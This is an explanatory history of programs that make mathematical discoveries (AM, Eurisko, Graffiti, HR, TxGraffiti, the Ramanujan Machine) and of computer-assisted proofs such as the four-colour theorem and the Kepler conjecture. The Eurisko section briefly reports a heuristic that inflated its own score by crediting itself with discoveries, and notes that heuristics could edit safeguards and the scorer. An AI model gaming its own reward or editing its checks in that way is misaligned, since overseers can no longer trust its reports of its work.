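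In a second paper with the same main title, Haase (1987) concedes that this might be "merely a philosophical complaint". AM could define addition on bags of Ts whatever anyone called them. Haase's more practical objection is that AM used CANONIZE only once. It could recognise only a few simple differences between lists, such as the order of their items, and found none among the Ts. A more general version might have gone on from numbers to fractions or arithmetic with remainders.

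Lenat's other contributions came before the run. He described heuristics as "compiled hindsight", and developed AM's by thinking about how mathematicians make discoveries. He tried not to add any rule that would lead to just one result, even if that meant AM would miss it, but admitted that there was no objective way to show he had succeeded. The starting concepts helped too. Lenat later wrote that AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little, because the program already had the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to addition and multiplication.

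Others could not easily check how much all this had helped. In a 1984 article also called *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna used the program to illustrate a wider problem in artificial intelligence. Researchers were building impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left others with little to build on. Ritchie and Hanna found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance" and questioned whether Lenat had described the program accurately. Haase thought their criticisms were careful, but saw in them a difference in temperament between theorists and experimentalists.

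Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown responded in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They gave a new explanation of AM's success, in which the way it represented concepts was crucial. The explanation was useful, but it also supported part of the complaint, because eight years after his thesis, Lenat was still working out why the system he built had succeeded.

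### Eurisko and the fleet game

AM's heuristics were fixed pieces of code, while Eurisko's were concepts with slots of their own, so the program could modify its heuristics the same way it modified mathematical ideas. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes trying the program on eight kinds of task. The most famous was Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction war game in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits.

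The game had more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 adjustable features, and a fleet could include up to 100 ships, so nobody could try every design. Tactics mattered little in most battles, and the better-designed fleet won. This suited Eurisko, which could simulate a battle to find out which fleet was better without asking anyone.

Lenat entered 146 concepts describing the game, along with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these differences into design rules, tested the rules on earlier battles, and used those that passed to choose its next alterations.

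Eurisko spent 1,300 hours of machine time on the game. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so it could have simulated at most 39,000 battles. Lenat reviewed its work after every 12 hours or so of running, which would amount to about a hundred reviews. He deleted rules that seemed wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the eventual win and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

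The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Almost all the other players brought about 20 large ships. In a typical battle, Eurisko's fleet lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the opponent lost about 5. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody on the project had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new design.

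Many of the winning ideas were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit still left enough. The fleet also included a tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. Eurisko had identified its value from a simulated battle in which the only survivor was a lifeboat that the other side could not destroy. If Eurisko was losing, it could leave this ship in the front line while it repaired all the others, then effectively restart the battle. Lenat admitted that very little of this would be useful to a real navy.

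Here the simulator judged the fleets, and did so reliably because the tournament used the same rules. Lenat judged the design rules, and sometimes caught mistakes that Eurisko would have spent a long time correcting. He seems to have kept up with the rules, since he could read a night's output the next morning. In one run, Eurisko had a separate agenda for the game, which shrank as the program ran out of things to try until Eurisko merged it back into the agenda for games in general. A second person reading the rules would not have given the program more to try.

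### Eurisko without an opponent

Eurisko also worked on the mathematics AM had started with. It began with about 200 concepts, and after 500 hours it had considered another 1,000 and rated 200 of them as interesting. People who inspected those 200 agreed. Lenat does not mention anyone inspecting the other 800, so the figures don't show how many good concepts Eurisko rejected. The program produced only two candidates an hour, and a person spending five minutes on each could have inspected all 1,000 in about two weeks.

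Eurisko produced 11 useful new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored these fields too thoroughly, or that Eurisko's mathematical knowledge was too rigidly organised.

The program's ratings of its own heuristics needed closer supervision. An early heuristic quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could modify any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat had to make some of the code impossible for them to modify. Later programs have also exploited their scorers, but Eurisko could edit the scorer itself.

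Circuit design gave Eurisko better opportunities for new results. It proposed devices for three-dimensional computer chips, worked out how each would behave, and compared them with devices it already had. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. Lenat thought this was roughly the right range for such a program. If one in five were good, nobody would need artificial intelligence to find them, and if only one in a billion were, the computers of the 1980s could not have searched for long enough. The project used about ten times as much computing as the fleet game and also needed a specialist, James Gibbons of Stanford. Gibbons soon decided that Eurisko was working at too fine a level of physical detail, and the team switched to a description based on paths that conduct current, a human change of representation like those Valdes-Perez found behind discoveries in other sciences.

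### Why the programs stalled

Lenat's first explanation was that AM ran out of suitable heuristics. As its concepts moved further from sets, it had fewer heuristics designed for them. By the time it was exploring numbers, it often had to rely on heuristics that applied to any object. AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, and *Evaluating AM* attributes the program's halt to this limitation much more than to a shortage of computing time or memory.

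Eurisko was supposed to solve this, but its first attempts to create heuristics were terrible. These failures led Lenat to an explanation he developed with Brown. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. Small edits to these programs often produced other meaningful concepts, because many elementary mathematical ideas are very short in Lisp. For instance, AM recognised a set of sets by checking that something was a set and that all its members were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" in that program gives the definition of a list of lists.

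Small edits produced useful results less often as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The problem was worse for heuristics, many of which had conditions or actions more than a page long. In one case Eurisko changed an "and" to an "or" in the condition that decided when a heuristic might be relevant. The new version was considered much more often but was relevant no more often than before. Lenat and his colleagues gradually split the heuristics into many small slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Small edits then began to produce useful heuristics again.

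Lenat changed the representation and the results improved, which is good evidence that representation mattered. Haase accepted this explanation but thought it incomplete, because a program also has to create new concepts in a form it can keep working on, which CANONIZE failed to do. He designed Cyrano to avoid that problem, but by 1987 it had not progressed far enough to show whether the design would work over many rounds of discovery.

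Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an artificial intelligence mailing list, complained that Lenat kept changing his diagnosis. Lenat had pointed first to heuristics, then to representation, and had recently proposed that such programs lacked the vast store of common knowledge that people share. Dietterich objected that nobody had tested any of these ideas rigorously. He suggested a simpler explanation, that perhaps so many interesting concepts lay close to AM's starting point that almost any search would have found some. He cited as support a program by Weimin Shen at Carnegie Mellon University, which used brute force to rediscover addition, multiplication, division, square roots and logarithms. Haase had estimated that multiplication was only one step from AM's starting concepts and divisors only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both.

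Dietterich's idea explains AM's early success better than it explains which concepts AM pursued. Shen's operators could find multiplication, but a program also has to recognise that such a concept deserves more attention than hundreds of others. Dietterich's idea also fits the stall, if good concepts become rarer further from the starting point. In that case, the rival diagnoses have a lot in common, because better heuristics would steer the program past more of the bad concepts and a better representation would bring the good ones closer to the start.

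Even so, human reading time was not the main limit on AM. AM produced a few hundred concepts, which one person could easily review, and its ratings had already separated most of the good ones from the bad. Lenat could not tell whether a few others were interesting, such as numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way, but there were too few of these cases for more reviewers to have made much difference.

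AM depended on Lenat to develop its ideas. He wrote that its very best work was brought "to full fruition only by a human developer", as when he built a theory of numbers with many divisors. More of Lenat's time would therefore have produced more mathematics, but he would have spent it as a co-author, doing work that AM could not do. In 1983 he listed four things that might have kept AM going: new ways of combining concepts, new heuristics, a new representation, and a good interface to a human expert. He thought the last two were the most promising.

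Lenat preferred not to have an expert judge results, though. He concluded that discovery programs needed subjects in which they could run or simulate their own experiments. An expert answering questions at a terminal could sometimes replace the outside world, but in Lenat's experience this was "never quite as good".

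## Programs that made mathematical conjectures, 1986 to 2025

AM's best conjectures were already famous, so nobody had to find out whether they were true. From the mid-1980s, other programs produced conjectures that mathematicians had not seen before. Someone had to read the new conjectures, prove or refute them, and decide whether the answers mattered. Any of these tasks could have limited what the programs achieved.

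### Graffiti

Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote the program Graffiti in the mid-1980s and announced its first conjectures in 1986. Most of them concern graphs, networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). An invariant is a number that depends only on how a graph's vertices are connected. Graffiti stored a collection of graphs with the values of their invariants and looked for inequalities that held for every graph in the collection. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between two vertices is never greater than the independence number, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. Fan Chung proved this in 1988. Such inequalities can be useful because some invariants take a very long time to compute, and a bound may be enough.

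Far too many inequalities pass when Graffiti tests them on its stored graphs. Fajtlowicz wrote that more than half of the program consisted of rules for deleting conjectures that were true but trivial or dull. DeLaVina, a student of Fajtlowicz who helped write the later versions, describes these rules and reruns several of them in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*.

The Beagle heuristic rejects inequalities between invariants that are too closely related. It places the invariants in family trees and counts the steps between them. For example, a graph's smallest and largest degrees are two steps apart (a vertex's degree is the number of edges that meet there). DeLaVina applied Beagle to 23 conjectures, six of them interesting and 17 dull. Requiring at least five steps between invariants removed 11 of the dull conjectures but also two of the interesting ones.

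The Dalmatian heuristic, which Fajtlowicz added in the early 1990s, keeps a bound only if it is better than every earlier bound for at least one stored graph. Suppose the program is searching for upper bounds on the independence number, α, and has three stored graphs: a path of three vertices, a complete graph of four vertices (every pair joined), and a star with a centre and three outer vertices. Let *n* be the number of vertices, δ the smallest degree and Δ the largest. The matching number, μ, is the largest number of edges that share no vertices. The values below come from *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (Davila, 2024).

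| Graph | α | *n* − μ | Δ² | μ | *n* − δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Complete graph | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Star | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the program considers four bounds in this order:

1. **α ≤ *n* − μ.** There are no earlier bounds to beat, and this one holds for all three graphs, so the program keeps it.
2. **α ≤ Δ².** This also holds for all three, but it is weaker than *n* − μ every time. The program rejects it.
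3. **α ≤ μ.** This would be a stronger bound for the path and the star, but it is false for both. The program rejects it.
4. **α ≤ *n* − δ.** This holds for all three graphs and lowers the bound for the complete graph from 2 to 1, so the program keeps it. It is at least as good as *n* − μ for every stored graph, so the program moves *n* − μ to a reserve list in case someone later refutes the new bound.

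The program now stops, because its bound equals α for every stored graph. The result depends heavily on which graphs are stored. Davila's table also includes a six-vertex graph for which α is 4, *n* − μ is 4 and *n* − δ is 5. Adding it would make *n* − μ useful again. Both bounds hold for all graphs, but each takes only a line or two to prove. The Dalmatian heuristic removes redundant conjectures, but a person still has to discard the easy ones.

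Fajtlowicz turned to the Dalmatian heuristic after two earlier versions of his program had produced more conjectures than anyone wanted to read. He wrote these versions, Forever and Whatever, in 1990. They could build more complicated formulas and had no rule for when to stop. He soon abandoned Forever because it made too many conjectures, and Whatever made even more. When DeLaVina reran Forever, it produced 374 conjectures in about an hour. Her own program, Graffiti.pc, which uses the Dalmatian heuristic, accepted 16 conjectures in a run of about 70 hours on one invariant. It also had stricter settings and far more graphs to test against, so the heuristic is not the only reason for the shorter list.

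Fajtlowicz pruned the conjectures further by hand. According to Colton and colleagues, he left out those he could easily prove and set aside those that followed from a stronger one. He gave two reasons for not announcing more: he did not want to send people too many trivial truths, and he wrote of the conjectures, "I can't estimate their value".

DeLaVina later re-enacted this sorting. Graffiti found 4,214 inequalities that held for all its stored graphs, and its filters cut them to 115. DeLaVina removed the known and obviously dull ones and sent the other 92 to Fajtlowicz, who picked out five within half an hour. He spent at most 20 seconds per conjecture on average, though he had been doing this for almost two decades. DeLaVina added two more. Fajtlowicz already knew that one of the seven was true, and the group soon proved another and refuted two.

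Computers could have done more of the checking. In another rerun, DeLaVina tested 61 conjectures on about 22,500 small graphs and found that 42 were false. Ten of the remaining 19 were trivial or easy to prove, which left nine worth a mathematician's time. In *A computational attack on the conjectures of Graffiti*, Brewster, Dinneen and Faber tested about 200 of the program's conjectures on every graph with up to 10 vertices and refuted more than 40. Fajtlowicz could not have run such tests routinely in the 1980s, when memory limits restricted Graffiti to about 200 graphs.

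By 2004 the announced conjectures were numbered up to 1,005. They had prompted more than 60 papers by 2000 and about 80 by the time DeLaVina wrote, including work by Paul Erdős and László Lovász. No other program in the survey by Colton and colleagues had nearly as much influence.

Reading the conjectures was a limit for Forever and Whatever until a better filter largely removed it. After that, proving was probably the main limit, since an expert could sort a hundred conjectures in an afternoon and then spend months on one of them. Proving is still an evaluation bottleneck, because mathematicians establish correctness by proof, but hiring more people to read the lists would have done little to relieve it.

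### HR

Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, could prove some of its own conjectures. It also invented concepts, whereas Graffiti mostly used invariants that Fajtlowicz had supplied. HR stored each concept as a table of examples and had ten production rules for turning old tables into new ones. For example, it could start with a table of each number's divisors, count the divisors, and pick out the numbers that are divisible by that count. Colton called these refactorable numbers. Nine is one, because it has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by three.

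One concept could often lead to about 20 others, and HR could also combine any two, so it had to choose which to develop. It gave each concept a weighted sum of several scores, with weights that the user set before the run:

- **Parsimony** was higher for concepts with smaller tables.
- **Novelty** was higher if few other concepts sorted the examples into the same groups.
- **Complexity** favoured concepts that took fewer earlier concepts to build.

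If two concepts had identical tables, HR conjectured that their definitions were equivalent. It scored the conjecture's surprisingness as the fraction of their underlying concepts that appeared in only one definition. If one definition used A, B and C and the other used A and D, three of the four concepts appeared in only one definition, so the score was 0.75.

HR then sent the conjecture to Otter, an automatic theorem prover. If Otter proved it, HR used the length of the proof as a rough measure of difficulty when rating the concepts involved. If Otter failed, a program called MACE looked for a counterexample. HR added any counterexample to its tables and recalculated its scores. When either program succeeded, nobody had to check whether the conjecture was correct.

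In their survey, written in 2000, Colton and colleagues name HR's biggest success as 14 interesting sequences of whole numbers that were missing from the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference database. The total later rose to 17 sequences accepted by the Encyclopedia, according to *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences* by Colton, Bundy and Walsh. HR did some of the selection by comparing its sequences with those in the Encyclopedia and pruning the output to highlight the most surprising. The Encyclopedia's editors decided which to accept. The survey does not give the number of sequences HR generated to get the 14, so the result reveals little about HR's yield.

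The Encyclopedia was also an imperfect test of novelty. According to MathWorld's *Refactorable Number*, Kennedy and Cooper had written about refactorable numbers in 1990 under the name "tau numbers". HR rediscovered them because they were missing from the database. The rediscovery still led to new mathematics. Colton conjectured that three consecutive numbers can never all be refactorable, and Zelinsky proved it in 2002.

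The main difficulty with HR was getting mathematicians interested in its results. One of its theorems states that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then so is the number of divisors. This is neat and easy to understand, but few mathematicians had been looking for it. Graffiti's conjectures had an advantage because they were about quantities that graph theorists already studied. Colton and colleagues also point out that, of the five programs they discussed, only Graffiti had been developed and used by mathematicians.

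### The Ramanujan Machine

*The Ramanujan Machine* (2019) introduced a system that looks for new formulas for constants such as π and *e*. Many of its formulas are continued fractions, in which each denominator contains another fraction. *Ramanujan in Computing Technology* (2021) gives this example:

*e* = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …))))

If you stop after successive terms, you get 3, 2.75, 2.7222, 2.7188 and 2.7183, which quickly approach *e* (about 2.71828).

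One of the system's search methods computes many simple expressions containing the constant and many continued fractions, then looks for matching values. Some matches are coincidences. If each side has a million values spread evenly between 0 and 1, about a hundred of the trillion possible pairs will agree to ten decimal places by chance. The system therefore recomputes the matches with much greater precision. Coincidental agreement to 50 decimal places is extremely unlikely, so a formula that still matches is almost certainly correct even without a proof.

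Some of the formulas were already known, and mathematicians have proved some of the others. *Ramanujan in Computing Technology* lists a proved formula for π and an unproved one for the logarithm of 2. It reports that most of the system's formulas for Catalan's constant (1 − 1/9 + 1/25 − 1/49 + …) were still unproved in 2021. Davila notes that mathematicians later proved, and often generalised, whole families of the formulas. One proof can therefore settle many conjectures, so a long list of open formulas may contain only a few separate problems.

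Mathematicians disagreed about what the formulas were worth. George Andrews, an authority on Ramanujan's work, found some of them impressive and hard to prove, but not of Ramanujan's calibre. The number theorist Frank Calegari was much harsher, arguing on his blog that the publicised formulas followed easily from known mathematics.

The formulas took seconds to read, and numerical checks left little doubt that they were correct. It was harder to tell how useful they were. A continued fraction that converges fast enough can prove that a constant is irrational, and by 2021 nobody had proved this for Catalan's constant. Number theorists would care a great deal about a formula that proved a constant irrational, but they have much less reason to work on proving one that only gives another way to calculate it.

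### TxGraffiti

Davila has developed TxGraffiti, a successor to Graffiti, since 2016. Instead of trying out formulas one by one, it chooses two invariants and calculates the straight line that stays above (or below) all the data while leaving the smallest total gap. With the three graphs in the earlier example, the best upper bound on α in terms of μ is:

α ≤ 5 − 2μ

This bound is exact for the complete graph and the star, and too high by 1 for the path, but it fails for some other graphs. For example, when every vertex in one group of four is joined to every vertex in another group of four, α and μ are both 4, but the formula gives a bound of −3. To avoid such mistakes, TxGraffiti uses a few hundred graphs that Davila has collected over several years, many of them extreme cases or counterexamples to earlier conjectures.

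The program ranks its conjectures by touch number, the number of stored graphs for which the two sides are equal. It then goes down the list and keeps each conjecture that is exact for at least one graph for which no earlier conjecture was exact. It also keeps alternative formulas that are exact for the same graphs as one it has accepted. A search on one invariant typically takes minutes and generates dozens to hundreds of conjectures before this filtering.

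One of its successes was the inequality α ≤ μ, which failed for the path and the star. TxGraffiti found that it held for all its regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same degree. Mathematicians proved this, then found a version that covers every connected graph with at least two vertices:

δ × α ≤ Δ × μ

For the star, both sides equal 3. The result for regular graphs is useful because computers can find μ quickly even for large graphs, while nobody knows a fast general method for computing α.

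Davila describes six TxGraffiti conjectures that mathematicians later proved. At least two of the proofs needed substantial structural analysis and many cases. He also lists open conjectures, including one that researchers have studied extensively but proved only in special cases. As with Graffiti after it adopted the Dalmatian heuristic, the main limit seems to be proving the conjectures, although AI systems that solve open problems may be easing it.

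The software can build bounds from several invariants at once, but the TxGraffiti website uses one at a time by default, partly because of readers' preferences. Experts often found longer formulas less useful, even when they gave tighter bounds, because they were harder to interpret and less likely to suggest a proof.

### Learning what is interesting

Colton and colleagues found six ways of measuring interestingness in the programs they surveyed. A program could favour candidates that fitted the available examples, differed from earlier output, seemed surprising, applied to many cases, were easy to understand, or served a purpose the user had chosen. These measures are all proxies for interestingness, and they can conflict. The mathematician John Conway said that a good conjecture "should be outrageous", which is hard to reconcile with favouring familiar, simple ones.

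The builders of these programs chose the measures themselves. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tried to have a computer find better ones. They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program can define concepts, make conjectures and send them to an automatic prover, using production rules similar to HR's. Their method, EvoAbstract, then worked as follows:

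1. A language model wrote short programs that rated how interesting a concept was.
2. Each rating program guided a series of 60-second runs in FERMAT.
3. The rating program's score was the average number of items it found from a fixed list. For number theory, the list had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a textbook.
4. The language model wrote new rating programs based on the best ones so far. Every eight rounds, it also extracted useful pieces of code for later programs to reuse.

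The table shows the average number of listed items found per run. Comprehensibility, which favours concepts built in few steps, was the best of the measures from HR. FunSearch is EvoAbstract without the step that extracts reusable code.

| Rating method | Starting from zero and counting | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field of 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
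| Comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The learned measures were much better than HR's when the program started from arithmetic, but only slightly better when it had to build arithmetic first. The gains came from the repeated rewriting and testing. Extracting reusable code made little difference. With measures that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt, the program found only 6.5 items on average when it started from arithmetic.

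These searches could run without anyone reading the output only because people had already decided what the program should find. The score rewarded rediscovery, so a new concept that mathematicians would value earned no points unless it led to something in the textbook. By the time a run reached prime numbers, it had accumulated so many other concepts that useful steps involving primes were hard to find. The learned measures also overrated equality, which led to many redundant or empty statements.

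In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) trained a simple statistical model to predict which theorems mathematicians had singled out. Contributors to Mathlib, the main library of formal proofs for Lean, had marked some as the main results of a file, while others had names or appeared on lists of important theorems. For each of these ways of singling out theorems, the model based its predictions on features such as the length of the statement and how many layers of earlier results the proof rests on. Given two theorems from the same field, only one of which had been singled out, the model ranked them correctly 78% to 83% of the time. A language model that read only the statements was correct 76% to 81% of the time, and the two together were correct 81% to 87% of the time.

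Mathematicians' preferences were also largely shared. A single set of weights retained at least 91% of the model's advantage over chance for each way of singling out theorems. These weights favoured theorems with deep proofs that were long compared with their statements. Knowing how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the predictions, so a program would not have to wait years for that evidence.

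A scorer this accurate would be a useful filter. In the earlier example, a reviewer can read 20 of 1,000 candidates a week, and only 20 of the 1,000 are good. Suppose a scorer ranks the good candidate above the bad one in 80% of pairs, and the scores of good and bad candidates follow bell curves of equal width. If the cut-off lets through 5% of the bad candidates, about a third of the good ones will pass. The reviewer would then find about 2.3 good results a week instead of 0.4.

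The model may not work as well on a program's raw output, because somebody had already judged every theorem in Mathlib worth including. Many of the model's features also describe the proof, which a new conjecture does not have. The statement alone was a good guide to which theorems people had named or put on lists, but predicting the main results of a file depended mostly on the proof.

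## Computer proofs too long for referees, 1976 to 2017

Conjectures made by programs mostly had to wait for someone to prove them. Mathematicians did have proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, but they could not be sure the proofs were right, because computers had done part of the work and nobody could follow every step. They already agreed that the theorems mattered, so they only had to evaluate whether the proofs were correct.

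### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie conjectured that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but it contained a mistake that nobody found for about a decade. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976.

Their argument supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of them. They drew up a list of configurations (small groups of neighbouring regions) and established two facts:

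1. The smallest five-colour map must contain at least one configuration on the list.
2. It cannot contain any of them. If it did, you could simplify that part of the map, colour the smaller map with four colours, and adjust the colouring until it worked for the original map too.

These facts contradict each other, so no map needs five colours. Gonthier explains in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that Appel and Haken worked through about 10,000 cases by hand and about a billion more by computer.

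Some mathematicians disliked the proof because it did not explain why the theorem was true. Others objected that programs often contain mistakes. Rerunning the program helped little because, as Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* (2008), a programmer's mistake produces the same wrong answer every time. The manual part was also hard to check and contained several small errors. In 1995 Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published a simpler proof with 633 configurations, which settled most of the doubts.

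In 2000 Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, began using the proof checker Coq to verify part of the 1995 code. He succeeded, but was not sure he had correctly specified what the code was supposed to do. The only way to be sure was to formalise the whole theorem, which he finished doing in 2005 with help from Benjamin Werner.

The largest configurations each involved about 20 million cases. Gonthier wrote a program inside Coq and proved that whenever it returned "true", the configuration could not occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. Running the program then counted as a proof, so he did not have to write one out for every case. This part took a few months of part-time work. The theory of maps took a few years, because Gonthier had to prove in full the steps for which mathematicians usually rely on pictures.

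### Belief as a social process

Three years after Appel and Haken's proof, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that long formal derivations would not convince anyone. They wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem gradually. Its author explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers then put the theorem in their own words, generalise it and use it in other work. Mathematicians accept the theorem if it survives all this.

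In one of their examples, American and Japanese topologists got contradictory results from long calculations. The two groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group confirmed the American result.

Their main target was program verification, which means proving that software does what its specification requires. They argued that nobody would read such a proof or explain it to a colleague, so people could only accept it on faith or reject it. They added that real programs keep changing and have complicated specifications. Allan Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, thanked them in a letter to the editor for explaining why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also wrote one, and later said that the paper made excellent observations but drew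 some wrong conclusions. He thought it compared sensible engineering without verification to a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

Gonthier's work suggests a better reply, that people can trust a proof checker without reading the proofs it accepts. A checker runs on many different proofs, so its faults are more likely to show up than those of a program written for one theorem. People still have to decide whether to trust the checker, but they don't have to decide again for each proof. The 1979 argument about specifications has held up better, since Gonthier ran into that problem. DeMillo and Lipton's 2026 paper extends the social argument to AI-generated mathematics.

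### The Robbins problem

Computer proofs can also be short. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins proposed a new set of axioms for Boolean algebra, the rules that govern "and", "or" and "not". Write + for "or" and *n* for "not". Robbins assumed that the order and grouping of additions make no difference, and added one equation:

*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

Every Boolean algebra satisfies this equation. Mathematicians failed for about 60 years to prove the converse, that any system obeying Robbins's axioms is a Boolean algebra. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebra Lemmas*, credits Steve Winker with proving in the early 1980s that the converse would follow from showing that some *C* and *D* satisfy *n*(*C* + *D*) = *n*(*C*).

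William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory used a program called EQP to look for a proof of Winker's condition. EQP combines equations to deduce new ones, and two expressions can match in an enormous number of ways. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives an example in which one of EQP's heuristics cut the number from 1,044,569 to 139. The heuristic could in principle have excluded every proof. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, McCune's 14 searches used about five weeks of processor time in total. The successful one took about eight days.

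The proof had about 15 steps. Some of the substitutions were hard to do by hand, but people could check them with ordinary algebra software. Hurd calls it the first checkable computer proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove. McCune posted *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* online in October 1996, and a journal published the solution in 1997. Evaluation therefore took at most about a year, after six decades in which nobody had found a proof.

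### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It combined a long mathematical argument with three kinds of computation:

- **Listing possible counterexamples.** Hales and Ferguson reduced the problem to one ball and its close neighbours, and represented each arrangement of neighbours as a graph. A computer listed about 5,000 graphs that a denser packing might contain.
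- **Ruling them out.** For each graph, the computer showed that the constraints on distances and angles contradicted one another. It first replaced them with simpler, linear constraints. For example, suppose *x* is at least 2 and *x* + *x*² is at most 3. Call the square *y*. Then *y* is at least 4, so *x* + *y* is at least 6, which is a contradiction.
- **Proving inequalities.** The argument also needed many inequalities in up to six variables. The computer proved them with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers.

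Interval arithmetic can prove, for example, that *x* − arctan(*x*) is positive whenever *x* is between 1 and 2. Over that range, *x* is at least 1 and arctan(*x*) is at most 1.108, so the difference is at least 1 − 1.108 = −0.108. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove the inequality. Splitting the range at 1.5 gives better bounds. In the lower half, arctan(*x*) is at most 0.983, so the difference is at least 1 − 0.983 = 0.017. In the upper half, it is at least 1.5 − 1.108 = 0.392. Both bounds are positive, so these two calculations prove the inequality for all of the infinitely many values of *x* in the range.

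Szpiro (2006) reports in *Proving the Proof* that Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, assigned twelve referees to Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture instead of the usual one to three. Gábor Fejes Tóth led them, and they did most of the work in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Hungary. They could not inspect all three gigabytes of code and data, so they checked the results for consistency and studied the reasoning behind the programs. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, count more than 50,000 lines of code by Hales and 137,000 by Ferguson.

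In July 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was sound. They had found no errors, but they could not be completely sure without checking every line of code. MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees would never be able to certify the proof because they had "run out of energy". The foreword to the published papers reported "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness" of the approach.

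Hales and Ferguson were partly responsible for the difficulty. Their manuscript consisted of five papers with slightly different notation and definitions. MacPherson had asked for a revision, but they did not want to spend another year on it. MacPherson thought a clearer manuscript might have led to a definite answer.

| Date | Event | Years since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | Hales and Ferguson announce the proof | 0 |
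| July 2002 | Referees report that they are 99% certain | 3.9 |
| January 2003 | Hales announces a project to write a formal proof | 4.4 |
| 2005 | The *Annals* publishes a shortened version | about 7 |
| 2006 | *Discrete & Computational Geometry* publishes the full proof | nearly 8 |
| August 2014 | Hales's team completes the formal proof | 16 |
| June 2017 | *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* publishes the formal proof | nearly 19 |

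Evaluation was clearly the bottleneck here, since another proof of the same kind would only have given the referees more to read. Other mathematicians could study the preprints from 1998 onward, so the bottleneck delayed certainty about the proof more than access to it.

### Flyspeck

In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls starting the formal proof out of frustration, to bypass the referees. The project, called Flyspeck, became a collaboration between groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. They wrote about half a million lines for the proof checker HOL Light and used another checker, Isabelle, to verify the list of graphs. Hales estimates that the project took 20 work-years.

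For comparison, Hales worked full-time on the original proof from January 1994 to August 1998, and Ferguson worked with him for about the last three years. Together they spent roughly eight person-years, so formalising the proof took more than twice as much work as finding it. Flyspeck saved the referees' time but needed far more time from the people writing the formal proof. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the final computation, which verified the inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours, or less than a week on parallel machines.

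Not all of those 20 years went into checking, because Hales spent much of the project improving the mathematics. In 2007 he adopted Christian Marchal's new way of dividing up space, which made the written argument much shorter. The formal proof therefore establishes the conjecture but does not show that every step of the 1998 proof was right.

While writing out the proof in more detail for the computer, the team found mistakes that the referees had missed in years of expert reading. They corrected hundreds of small errors and one incomplete argument, which was a real gap in the proof. *The Kepler Conjecture* (Hales and Ferguson, 2011), a volume that collects the main papers, includes the repair. The referees' confidence in the theorem itself was justified.

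### What a proof checker leaves to people

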